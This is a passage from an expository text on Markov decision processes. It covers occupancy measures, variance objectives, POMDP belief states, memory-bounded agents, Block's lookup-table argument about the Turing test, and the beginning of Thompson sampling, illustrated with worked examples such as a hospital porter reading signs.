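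Suppose the watchman stands at the front gate on the first night and at the back gate every night after that, and γ is 0.9. The front gate then has discounted occupancy 1 and the back gate 9. The stationary policy with the same occupancies sends him to the front gate with probability 1/10 every night. The two policies have the same discounted totals but different probabilities on individual nights.

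The result doesn't require a finite state space. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states it for very general spaces, including continuous ones, and credits the proof to Borkar's 1988 work on countable state spaces.

Discounting does matter, because it keeps the totals finite. In an example from *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), an agent chooses at random between two actions at the first step and takes action 1 for ever after. Without discounting, action 2 has a total of 1/2 and action 1 an infinite total. A stationary policy that ever takes action 2 takes it infinitely often on average, and one that never takes it has a total of zero, so none gives 1/2. (The paper says "Markovian" where this text says "stationary". A Markov policy whose rules change with time matches the example easily.)

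In a related example from the same paper, the agent takes action 1 for one step, action 2 for two steps, action 1 for four, and so on, doubling each time. Both totals are infinite, so the formula for π' gives infinity divided by infinity. Long-run frequencies don't help either, because the share of steps on which the agent has taken action 1 keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

### Why expected reward does not require history

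Let r_t(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s at time t. The expected total is

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) · r_t(s, a),

because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. The policy enters this formula only through the probabilities that Derman and Strauch's theorem preserves. Mansour (1999), in *The Return Function*, concludes that a history-dependent policy and its Markov counterpart have the same expected return over any number of steps, the same long-run average and the same discounted return. With discounting and a reward function that doesn't change, the expected return is the sum of ν(s, a) · r(s, a), so a stationary policy can also match it.

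No history-dependent policy can therefore earn more on average than the best that Markov policies can achieve. Randomisation doesn't raise this maximum either. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Working backwards from the last decision, one can replace each random choice with a best action. So when the horizon is finite, a search for the highest expected reward in the flour shop can be limited to the 28-entry tables, without considering the ones with millions of entries.

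The argument requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the owner pays the watchman one coin each time he returns to the previous night's gate. Over ten nights he earns nine coins under the single-toss policy and 4.5 on average under the nightly-toss policy, even though each night's probabilities are the same under both. A reward may also depend on the next state, because the environment turns each pair (s_t, a_t) into s_{t+1} in the same way under both policies.

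### What the Markov counterpart changes

The gardener waters on both mornings with probability 1/8, after the history (D, P, D). The same weekend has probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24 for her Markov counterpart. The counterpart also waters after some moist Saturdays, which the gardener never does, and has six possible runs, compared with her four. A neighbour who kept separate tallies for Saturday and Sunday could not tell the two gardeners apart, but one who kept a diary of which Saturday went with which Sunday could.

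The counterpart also depends on the start distribution. Let q be the probability of dry soil on Saturday. The histories (D, P, D) and (M, L, D) then have probabilities q/4 and (1 − q)/2, so the counterpart must assign probability q/(2 − q) to pouring on a dry Sunday. This probability is 1/3 when dry and moist Saturdays are equally likely, 1 when Saturday is always dry, and 0 when it is never dry, so no single Markov policy matches her for all three start distributions.

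Feinstein and colleagues show the consequences when actions use two resources, say money and time. Their example has two states, A and B, and the actions don't affect the moves between them. One action uses a unit of money, the other a unit of time. An agent could decide to spend only money if the run began in A and only time if it began in B. A Markov policy can carry out either half of this plan but not both, because once the two starts have led to the same state, its choice can't depend on where the run began.

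This dependence on the start state causes no problem when the objective is a single expected reward. RL Theory applies the matching result to each start state separately to show that history gives no advantage from any of them. It then proves that one stationary policy is best from all of them.

The Markov counterpart of a deterministic policy may have to be random. The gardener never tosses a coin, but a deterministic Markov rule would make her water either every dry Sunday or none. The probability of watering dry soil on Sunday would then be 3/8 or zero instead of 1/8. Mansour remarks that the theorem fails for deterministic policies because randomness is what allows one rule for a state to stand in for all the histories that lead there.

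Randomising can be useful in itself when there are several objectives. In another example from Feinstein and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two equal costs of different kinds. Tossing a coin splits the expected cost evenly between the two kinds. No deterministic policy achieves this split, and no policy can make one expected cost lower than in the even split without raising the other.

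### When the variance matters

The variance of the total of ten rewards is the sum of their separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of the 45 pairs, where covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The watchman's reward on each night has variance 1/4. Under the nightly-toss policy the covariances are zero, so the total has variance 2.5. Under the single-toss policy each covariance is also 1/4, which adds 2 × 45 × 1/4 = 22.5 and raises the variance to 25. Covariances depend on the joint distribution of the run, which the theorem does not preserve.

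In this case the Markov policy is the less risky of the two, but using history can also reduce risk. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example with two decisions. An agent can stop immediately with nothing or continue. If it continues, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1 for certain. It wants the highest expected total achievable with zero variance.

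If the agent's second choice ignores the first reward, it can avoid variance only by stopping and earning nothing. If it remembers the first reward, it can go on and choose a second reward of 1 after a 0, or 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The history has to include the reward because the states and actions don't reveal it. The Markov counterpart of this policy also goes on, but tosses a coin for the second choice. Its expected total is still 1, but its variance is 1/2.

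After receiving 1, an agent of this kind turns down another 1 that it could have for certain. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that minimising variance can lead to such counterintuitive behaviour, and that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early gains may even seek losses later. Whether it is sensible to minimise variance is a separate question from which policies can do it.

### Adding the running total to the state

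The only part of its history that the agent in this example needs is the total reward so far. If we take the state to be the pair (s_t, w_t), where w_t is the total reward received before time t, the compensating policy is Markov. Derman and Strauch's theorem applies to this enlarged process, so for any history-dependent policy, some randomised Markov policy on the pair gives the same distribution of the final total, and therefore the same mean and variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this argument to show that randomised policies based on the time, the state and the running total achieve every combination of mean and variance that randomised history-dependent policies can.

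Without randomisation this is no longer true. Suppose a chance event with probability 1/4 occurs early in the run and affects nothing afterwards. Later the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance of the total must not exceed 1/2. A deterministic rule that uses only the current state and the total so far must decline the gamble. A deterministic rule that uses the history can use the event as a coin toss and accept the gamble only if it occurred, which gives a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 7/16.

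Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, study a version of the problem where a deterministic rule suffices. They set no limit on the variance, and maximise the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ expresses how much the agent dislikes risk. Their proof uses the fact that the variance of a total R is the smallest value that E[(R − y)²] can take as y varies, reached when y is the mean. The highest possible score is therefore the maximum, over all policies and all numbers y, of

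E[R − λ(R − y)²].

For a fixed y, this is the expectation of a quantity that depends only on the final total. If we include y_t, defined as y minus the rewards so far, in the state, the objective becomes an ordinary sum of the usual reward at each step and a final penalty of λ times the square of the final y_t. A deterministic Markov policy on (s_t, y_t) is then optimal, by the usual argument for expected reward. On the original state, this policy is deterministic and history-dependent, and Xia and Yu point out that it may not be matched by any Markov policy on that state.

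In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, take λ = 4 and y = 1. After a first reward of 1, nothing remains of y, so adding 0 scores 0 and adding 1 scores 1 − 4 = −3. After a first reward of 0, all of y remains, so adding 1 scores 1 and adding 0 scores −4. The optimal rule therefore adds 0 after a reward of 1 and adds 1 after a reward of 0, which scores 1 overall. The best policy that ignores the first reward always goes on and adds 1, which scores 1/2.

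Finding the right y can be difficult because the best attainable score, as a function of y, may have several peaks. Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and resetting y to that policy's mean. It is guaranteed only to reach one of the peaks, not necessarily the highest. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for a portfolio problem and a queueing problem, but only local optima for an inventory problem. Some difficulty is unavoidable, since Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

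### Other goals, and discounted rewards

Agents may care about other features of the return, such as the chance of exceeding a threshold or the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat many such goals with one added variable, which they call "stock". The stock starts at a chosen value c_0 and changes after each reward r according to

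c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1}) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. Measured from time t, an earlier reward is worth more than a later one, so past rewards have to grow as the run goes on. The stock plus the discounted future return is then always proportional to c_0 plus the return from the start, so an agent that controls the first sum also controls the second.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their methods work in finite-horizon problems if the goal meets two conditions. It must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every start, it is still at least as good when the start is random. It must also be indifferent to γ, meaning that scaling all returns by the discount factor never reverses a preference. If either condition fails, there is an environment in which choosing the apparently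 best action at each step leads to a suboptimal policy. For infinite discounted problems, they add a continuity condition and prove that the three conditions together are sufficient. Whether the continuity condition is necessary is an open question.

Variance by itself violates the first condition. If one start gives a certain return of 0 and another gives a certain return of 1, both returns have zero variance, but choosing between the starts with a fair coin gives a variance of 1/4. Xia and Yu's reformulation avoids this problem. For a fixed y, completing the square shows that their objective is equivalent to minimising the expected squared distance between R and the target y + 1/(2λ), which is one of the objectives that Ávila Pires and colleagues can handle when the horizon is finite.

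Infinite runs need extra care, for example when the goal is to maximise the probability of a positive return. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait. The discounted reward is still positive after any finite number of steps, so waiting always looks as good as taking the reward now. But an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their method can produce the policy of always waiting even when it starts its calculation from the optimal policy.

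The initial stock can also set the agent's goal. In the Atari game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent and then varied its final score, within a range, by changing the initial stock. A single Markov policy on the enlarged state thus covered a family of goals.

### What enlarging the state costs

Any history-dependent policy becomes Markov if the state contains the entire history, but this gains nothing because each state then occurs at most once in a run. An added variable is useful when it summarises many histories. The watchman's single-toss policy becomes Markov if the state includes the first night's gate, which has only three values: front, back and not yet chosen. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, their running total over T steps takes at most 2KT + 1 values, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis note. With arbitrary rewards, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially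 with T.

Delays produce the same kind of growth. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) considers an agent whose actions take effect m steps after it chooses them, as might happen with a robot or a trading system. Adding the m pending actions to the state removes the delay from the problem, but multiplies the number of states by the number of actions to the power m. With four actions and a delay of ten steps, that is a factor of about a million.

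Derman and colleagues argue that this enlargement is unnecessary, because a Markov policy on the original state can do as well as any history-dependent policy if its rules may change with time. A small example suggests that this claim is too strong. Suppose the delay is one step. From the start state, the environment moves to A or B with equal probability. A leads to C with probability 0.9 and to D with probability 0.1, and B leads to C with probability 0.1 and to D with probability 0.9. An action earns a reward of 1 if it is "left" in C or "right" in D, and the next action earns a reward of 1 if it repeats the previous action.

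The agent must choose the first of these actions a step early, when it sees A or B. It should choose left after A and right after B, for an average reward of 0.9, and then repeat its choice, for a reward of 1. Under a Markov policy, the second choice can depend only on whether the agent sees C or D, which doesn't show for certain which action is pending. The average total reward is then at most 1.8, compared with 1.9 for a policy that uses the history. The algorithm that Derman and colleagues tested uses the pending actions to predict the state in which the new action will take effect. It did better than the standard alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments.

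## A signal seen once and needed later: memory, and different machines for one policy

Each morning a hospital porter pushes a trolley from the lift to a ward that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sign by the lift points to the correct side. He walks down a long corridor with no doors, windows or marks, and has to turn left or right at the junction at the far end.

At the junction, his latest observation is the junction itself, which looks the same every morning. Any rule that uses only this observation and the time therefore turns left with the same probability q whichever side the ward is on. It succeeds with probability q on half of the mornings and 1 − q on the other half, so its average success rate is 1/2 whatever q is. A history-dependent rule that turns left if o_1 was "left", and right otherwise, always succeeds.

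Derman and Strauch's theorem about Markov policies doesn't help such a rule, because the state includes the side the ward is on, which the porter can't see at the junction. If we apply the theorem's formula to his latest observation anyway, it pools the mornings with a left sign and those with a right sign, and produces a rule that tosses a coin at the junction.

The porter could manage without a memory of his own if he always pushed the trolley along the wall on the side the sign pointed to. His position on arrival would then record which way the sign had pointed, so his latest observation would be enough.

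Problems of this kind are partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent doesn't see the environment's state. After action a, the environment moves from state s to state s' with probability p(s' | s, a), and the agent then receives observation o with probability p(o | s', a). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building where some corridors look like corners. A robot without memory must follow the same rule in all places that look the same. Random choices can help it, because a fixed response to each observation tends to trap it in loops. To act really well, though, it needs to remember what it has seen and done.

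### Three unreliable signs

Suppose that the hospital replaces the sign with three worse ones along the first part of the corridor. Each points to the correct side with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. If the porter follows any one of them, he succeeds with probability 0.8. If he goes the way that most of them point, he succeeds when all three are correct or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

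(Two signs would be no better than one. When they disagree he can only guess, and when they agree he does what the first sign alone would have made him do.)

A belief state b_t gives the probability of each hidden state, given the history h_t. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_{t+1}(s') = p(o | s', a) · Σ_s p(s' | s, a) · b_t(s) / P(o | b_t, a).

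The sum is the probability of s' before the agent takes the new observation into account. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to one.

The ward doesn't move while the porter is walking, so in his case the sum is just his old belief. If he thinks the ward is on the left with probability b, a left sign changes this to 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)). The calculation is easier in odds, because each left sign multiplies the odds on "left" by four and each right sign divides them by four. Starting from even odds, one left sign gives a probability of 4/5, two give 16/17 and three give 64/65. A right sign after two left signs brings the probability back to 4/5.

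Beliefs can also change when the agent appears to see nothing new. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four squares form a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the opposite direction. A move into the end of the row leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each square other than the goal. After one move east that doesn't reach the goal, its beliefs for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it is now probably at the eastern end, because from the second square it would probably have reached the goal.

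### Why beliefs are enough for reward

To maximise expected reward, an agent needs only its belief and can discard its history. If the reward depends on the hidden state and the action, the expected reward for action a at the last decision is Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a). Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same best action.

Now suppose that the best expected reward attainable from time t + 1 onwards depends only on the belief at time t + 1. At time t, the belief and the action determine the expected reward for that step and the probability of each next observation. The belief, the action and that observation determine the next belief. The best expected total from time t therefore depends only on the belief at time t, and the same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first decision. The belief thus acts as the state of a fully observed Markov decision process.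 With discounting and no final step, a stationary policy on beliefs is optimal.

At the junction, turning left succeeds with probability b and turning right with probability 1 − b. The best attainable reward is the larger of the two, so its graph against b is a V with a minimum of 1/2 at b = 1/2. Kaelbling and colleagues show that for any finite number of decisions, the graph is likewise the upper surface of finitely many flat pieces, one for each useful plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation.

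An agent can do badly if it acts as if the most probable state were the true one, as their best-known example shows. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random and the problem starts again. If the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, the right-hand door is probably safe, but opening it has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. After two sounds from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about 6.7.

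With future rewards discounted, the optimal policy is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. The agent can follow it without calculating probabilities, by tracking the difference between the two counts, which takes five values, from −2 to 2. If listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the agent must wait for a lead of five, and the difference takes eleven values. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general limit on the memory an optimal policy needs, relative to the size of the problem.

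### Policies that are not functions of belief

Suppose the porter trusts the first sign and ignores the others. The signs (left, right, right) and (right, right, left) both leave a probability of 1/5 that the ward is on the left, but he turns left after the first series and right after the second, which a function of the belief can't do. His rule is still a policy, although a search for the highest reward can leave it out because it succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.896.

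The three signs can appear in eight combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 deterministic rules for the junction. The eight combinations lead to only four different beliefs, so 2^4 = 16 of the rules are functions of the belief.

Whether a policy is a function of the belief also depends on the environment. If the signs pointed at random, the porter's belief would stay at 1/2 whatever he saw, and even the majority rule would no longer be a function of that belief. The rule would still be the same function of the history.

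Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that to calculate beliefs, an agent needs perfect knowledge of how the environment works, which a learner doesn't have. They bring together methods in which the agent keeps an "agent state", any memory it can update step by step, and uses it to choose actions.

### Three machines, one policy

We consider three ways the porter could carry out the majority policy. To keep the list of histories short, we leave out the blank stretch of corridor, so he sees the signs at his first three decisions and the junction at his fourth. His only action before the junction is to walk on, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 22 possible histories.

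- **A table of histories.** He carries a card with 22 lines, finds the line that matches everything he has seen and done, and does what it says.
- **A finite-memory machine.** He keeps track of whether he has seen no right signs, one, or at least two. At the junction he turns right if he has seen at least two, and left otherwise.
- **A belief calculator.** He starts with a probability of 1/2, updates it by Bayes' rule at each sign, and turns towards the more probable side.

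| Signs, in any order | Line on the card | Right signs in memory | Belief in "left" | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three left | Left | None | 64/65 | Left |
| Two left, one right | Left | One | 4/5 | Left |
| One left, two right | Right | At least two | 1/5 | Right |
| Three right | Right | At least two | 1/65 | Right |

The odds on "left" are 4 to the power L − R, where L and R are the numbers of left and right signs. They are above one exactly when L is greater than R, which with three signs means at most one right sign. All three methods therefore give the same action at the junction, and before it the porter walks on under each of them. Since a policy is a function from histories to actions, and functions that give the same output for every input are identical, the porter has the same policy whichever method he uses.

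With 101 signs, the card would need about 2.5 × 10^30 lines for the junction alone, while the machine would only need to count up to 51.

They may also disagree if the set of histories grows. Suppose the hospital adds two more signs and the porter sees (right, right, left, left, left). His card has no line for this history, the finite-memory machine turns right, and the belief calculator turns left. On the larger set of histories, the machine and the calculator have different policies that agree on the first 22 histories.

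### The least memory that a policy needs

Abel and colleagues define a "bounded agent" by four things: a finite set of memory states, a start state m_0, an update function u and an action function f. In the notation used here,

m_t = u(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) and π(a | h_t) = f(a | m_t),

with a blank in place of the missing action at the first step. The action depends on the memory state alone, so a new observation can influence it only through the update.

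The memory state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as a neural network's weights and any stored observations. Abel and colleagues note that their definition therefore covers every agent built so far that has no access to random bits, including game-playing programs such as MuZero. They acknowledge that requiring a deterministic update makes the definition slightly less general.

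The porter's finite-memory machine has five memory states. In three of them he walks on, remembering no right signs, one, or at least two. In the other two he turns, left in one and right in the other. No smaller machine would work. After two left signs he will turn left whatever the third sign shows, after two right signs he will turn right, and after one of each his turn depends on the third. He therefore needs three different states while he is still walking, plus separate states for turning left and turning right, because those require different actions.

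The general principle is that two histories may share a memory state when the policy continues identically after both. Formally, histories h and h' are equivalent if π(a | hk) = π(a | h'k) for every action a and every continuation k, including the empty one. If every continuation can follow every history, the least number of memory states is the number of classes of equivalent histories:

1. A smaller machine would put two histories from different classes into the same state. From then on it would treat them identically, although the policy does not.
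2. The classes themselves can serve as memory states. If two histories are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same action and observation, so the update from one class to the next is well defined.

When some continuations are impossible, a machine can save memory in more ways, but using one may rule out another. In the three-sign corridor, no continuation that leads to the junction is possible both after one sign and after two. The history of one left sign could therefore share a state with the history of two left signs or the history of two right signs, but not both, because those two histories need separate states.

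A memory that holds a fixed number of recent observations can use far more states than the task requires. Abel and colleagues show that a policy based on the last k observations needs at most |O|^k memory states in the long run, where |O| is the number of possible observations. If twenty blank steps separate the original, reliable sign from the junction, the porter must remember his last 22 observations. With four possible observations (left, right, blank and junction), the bound is 4^22, about 18 trillion states. If he remembers only the sign, four states are enough: two for walking, which store its direction, and two for turning.

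Abel and colleagues recalculate the minimum number of states as the run proceeds, considering only futures that can still occur, so the minimum can never rise. By the time the porter reaches the junction, he needs only one state because only one action remains. They propose that an agent's behaviour has "converged" when the minimum can fall no further.

### A policy that no finite memory can carry out

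The corridor may now contain any number of signs before the junction. The porter turns left if he has seen more left signs than right signs, and right otherwise.

If five right signs and the junction follow a run of five left signs, he must turn right, because the signs are tied. If they follow a run of eight, he must turn left. The two runs therefore need different memory states. The same argument applies to any two runs of left signs with different lengths, so there are infinitely many classes. A machine with n memory states must put at least two of the first n + 1 such runs into the same state, and will then turn the wrong way after one of them.

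A program for this policy is easy to write if its memory can grow. The program stores the difference between the two counts, and 21 binary digits are enough for a million signs. An ordinary computer with fixed memory fails eventually, but at one sign a second, a 64-digit binary counter would last about 290 billion years.

A finite machine can also earn almost the same reward as the unlimited majority rule without having the same policy. Suppose that the porter stops counting when either side is five ahead, and resumes when a sign points the other way, so the difference he tracks takes only eleven values. If each sign is correct with probability 0.8, he will turn the correct way more than 99.9 per cent of the time after a long series. But after eight left signs followed by five right signs, his count is zero, although left signs are three ahead overall.

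### Policies that no program computes

Even a computer with unlimited memory cannot compute most policies. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all the programs that compute deterministic policies. We can also number all the finite histories. Suppose the agent always has two actions, and define a policy that, after the n-th history, takes the action that the n-th program does not take. This policy differs from every n-th program after the n-th history, so no program computes it.

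To make "most" precise, suppose we choose a deterministic policy by tossing a fair coin for each of the infinitely many histories. Any particular policy has probability zero, and so do all the policies on the numbered list together, because a numbered list of zeros adds up to zero. The chosen policy is therefore almost certainly one that no program computes.

Even a policy that ignores every observation and depends only on the time can be impossible to compute. Suppose all computer programs are listed in numbered order, and an agent chooses "left" at its n-th decision if the n-th program would eventually stop running, and "right" otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no program can compute this policy.

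If an agent tosses a coin at each decision, its actions will almost certainly form a sequence that no program could produce. But its policy gives each action probability 1/2 after every history, and a program can compute that immediately.

### When two machines count as equivalent

Mathematicians can also compare machines without referring to whole histories. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) does this for deterministic agents in deterministic environments. Each agent has an action function, which picks an action based on the agent's memory state, and an update function, which computes the next memory state from the current one, the action and the resulting observation. Two agents with the same set of memory states are equivalent if, in every environment and from every starting point, one round of interaction leaves them with the same memory and reward and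 leaves the environment in the same state.

The theorem matches the classes of equivalent agents one to one with "process functions", which physicists use to study causal order. Here, a process function w takes a memory state m and an observation o, and returns a new memory state and an action. It must satisfy the consistency condition that, for every memory state m and every function g from actions to observations, there is exactly one observation o such that o = g(a), where a is the action in w(m, o).

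This condition prevents the action from depending on a later observation. Suppose that, from the same memory state, observations o and o' led to different actions. We could then choose a function g that returns o for the action that o led to and o' for the action that o' led to. Both observations would satisfy the condition, but only one is allowed to. The action must therefore depend on the memory state alone, as it does for an agent.

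Two agents are in the same class if they differ only in how they would update their memory after an action they never take in that memory state. With two memory states, two actions and two observations, there are four action functions and 2^8 = 256 update functions, which makes 1,024 agents. Only four of the eight entries in each update function affect the agent's class, so there are 4 × 2^4 = 64 classes. The gardener example had 1,024 policies and 64 trajectory distributions for a similar reason.

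Wilson's equivalence differs from having the same policy in two ways. First, equivalent agents may respond differently after a history that contains an action neither would take, so their full policies can differ. Second, the equivalence does not cover the porter's card, counter and belief calculator, because they have different sets of memory states. To show that they share a policy, one has to compare their actions after each history.

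### Block's lookup table

It matters little whether a porter counts signs or consults a card, but the same choice of mechanism is much more controversial when the policy is for conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some philosophers and computer scientists have taken passing as sufficient for intelligence.

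In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to refute the most defensible version of this view, which holds that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. This definition covers remarks that nobody actually makes, so it concerns what the system would say as well as what it has said. Because it requires only a capacity, it doesn't exclude intelligent people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupidly.

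Block imagines a team of programmers who write a sensible reply to every opening remark a judge could type, then a reply to every possible response, and so on for an hour of conversation. A person can type only finitely many different strings in an hour, so the tree is finite. A machine that stores this tree finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next reply. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls "psychologism".

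The machine is a conversational version of the porter's card. Its tree is a reduced strategy, because it contains no replies for conversations in which the machine itself had said something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls the thought experiment "Blockhead" and reports that people often present it as a knockdown objection to the test.

In reply to the worry that he is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds, Block says that Martians who talked and acted as we do could be intelligent even if their brains worked quite differently. He excludes only some kinds of processing. As an analogy, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games would look brilliant but would be no evidence of his own ability.

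Critics have also objected to the size of the table, which Block roughly estimates at 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports an argument by Copeland and Proudfoot that Turing never meant to define thinking. Block's answer leaves open the weaker claim that passing the test could be good evidence of thought in the real world, if no such table can exist there.

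A defender of the behavioural definition could add a condition that excludes enormous tables. McDermott cites a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program must be of reasonable size, which would force it to compress its information about the world. Block considers a similar condition, that a system must avoid exponential growth in the search for replies. He answers that adding this condition gives up the original position, because it means judging intelligence partly by internal processing. He also doubts that the condition would exclude every unintelligent system. He suspects that a computer that predicted your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be intelligent, even though it would need no enormous search.

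The table also runs out after an hour. Block replies that people can't continue for ever either, and that the programmers could prepare a table for any length of test a person could complete. If critics say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired, they are appealing to the mechanisms behind human conversation, which a behaviourist can't do. This answers the objection when the table is compared with people, but the table still has a smaller domain than many policies. Like the porter's card, it gives no action after a history that its makers left out.

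In his own reply, McDermott challenges the verdict on the machine. He asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists have built a computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could transform that program, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies, much as a compiler speeds up a program by calculating results in advance, so no team of writers would have to invent the conversations. McDermott argues that if we would attribute thoughts to the original program, we should also attribute them to the optimised version. He thinks the lookup routine seems stupid only because we compare it with a person, when we should consider the whole table.

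This weakens the remark about the toaster, because the intelligence in the replies no longer has to belong to human programmers. The argument is less convincing as a proof that the table thinks. The transformation preserves the replies by design, but the dispute is over whether it also preserves whatever made the original program intelligent. One could equally say that the thinking happened while the procedure was building the table, and that the finished machine only plays back the results. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the possibility of an intelligent table out of hand, and his argument supports that.

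Both sides accept that a lookup table and a thinking speaker could produce the same replies in every possible conversation. They disagree about whether intelligence depends on anything besides those replies. The definition of a policy can't settle this, because by design it covers only the replies.

### What a policy omits

A policy does not include the computation behind the agent's choices. The porter's card, counter and calculator require different amounts of memory and effort, and they can fail in different ways. A misprint on the card affects one history, while a mistake in the calculator's figure for the reliability of the signs could affect many. People therefore need to know an agent's mechanism to repair or modify it, or to predict how it will deal with an opponent that can read its program.

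A policy also omits running time, unless the model includes it. In the corridor, nothing else happens until the porter makes each choice, whether he needs a second or an hour. In conversation, delays can reveal the mechanism. McDermott observes that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a table's equal speed on both questions would reveal that it wasn't a person. He solves this by storing a time with every character of every reply, which makes the timing part of the action and hence part of the policy. The time the machine takes to find the entry remains outside the policy, provided the machine is fast enough to meet its schedule.

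A policy also doesn't include the agent's reasons. One porter wants to reach the ward and believes that each sign is correct with probability 0.8. Another wants to avoid the ward and believes that each sign is wrong with probability 0.8. After each of the 22 histories, both turn the way most of the signs point. If a nurse could stop them and ask why, their answers would count as further actions, and their policies on this larger set of histories might differ. But the second porter could lie and give the first porter's answer, and then these larger policies would also be the same.

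## A learner choosing between two slot machines: learning as a fixed policy

The hospital porter knew how reliable his signs were and only had to combine them, but a gambler facing two unfamiliar slot machines doesn't know how often each one pays. On each play, machine 1 pays one coin with probability θ_1 and machine 2 pays one coin with probability θ_2. These probabilities never change. In each round she plays one machine and sees whether it pays. To collect as many coins as possible, she has to weigh the machine that has paid better so far against the one she knows less about. Statisticians call this a "bandit problem" because "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine.

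The environment has only one state, like the night watchman's site. The learner's history begins with a blank observation, which we leave out below. If she wins on machine 1 and then loses on machine 2, we write her history as (1, W, 2, L).

### Thompson sampling

One way to play goes back to William Thompson (1933), who in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* defended using data, "however meagre", to guide an action we must take before we can collect more. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) report in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that he proposed his method for clinical trials with two treatments. Researchers largely ignored it for decades, until companies such as Google and Microsoft took it up.

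The gambler starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each machine. After w wins and l losses on a machine, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of its rate θ proportional to θ^w · (1 − θ)^l. This is the Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. In each round she then does three things:

1. She draws one possible rate for each machine at random from that machine's current distribution.
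2. She plays the machine with the higher draw.
3. She adds the result to that machine's wins or losses.

She draws a plausible rate for each machine from her current beliefs, so she plays machine 1 with exactly the probability, given her history, that machine 1 has the higher rate. Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading, in which she imagines a payout for each machine rather than a rate.

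In the first round both machines have the same distribution, so she plays machine 1 with probability 1/2. After the history (1, W, 2, L), the density of machine 1's rate is 2x and the density of machine 2's rate is 2(1 − y). The probability that machine 2's rate lies below x is 1 − (1 − x)², or 2x − x². Averaging this over the possible values of x gives

d_3(1 | 1, W, 2, L) = ∫ 2x · (2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6,

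where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

Counting gives the same answer. The larger of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density 2x, and the smaller of two has density 2(1 − y). We can draw four numbers and compare the larger of the first pair, for machine 1, with the smaller of the second pair, for machine 2. Machine 2 has the higher value only if the two lowest numbers are the first pair. The two lowest numbers are equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs, so machine 2 has the higher value with probability 1/6.

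| History | Probability of playing machine 1 next |
|---|---|
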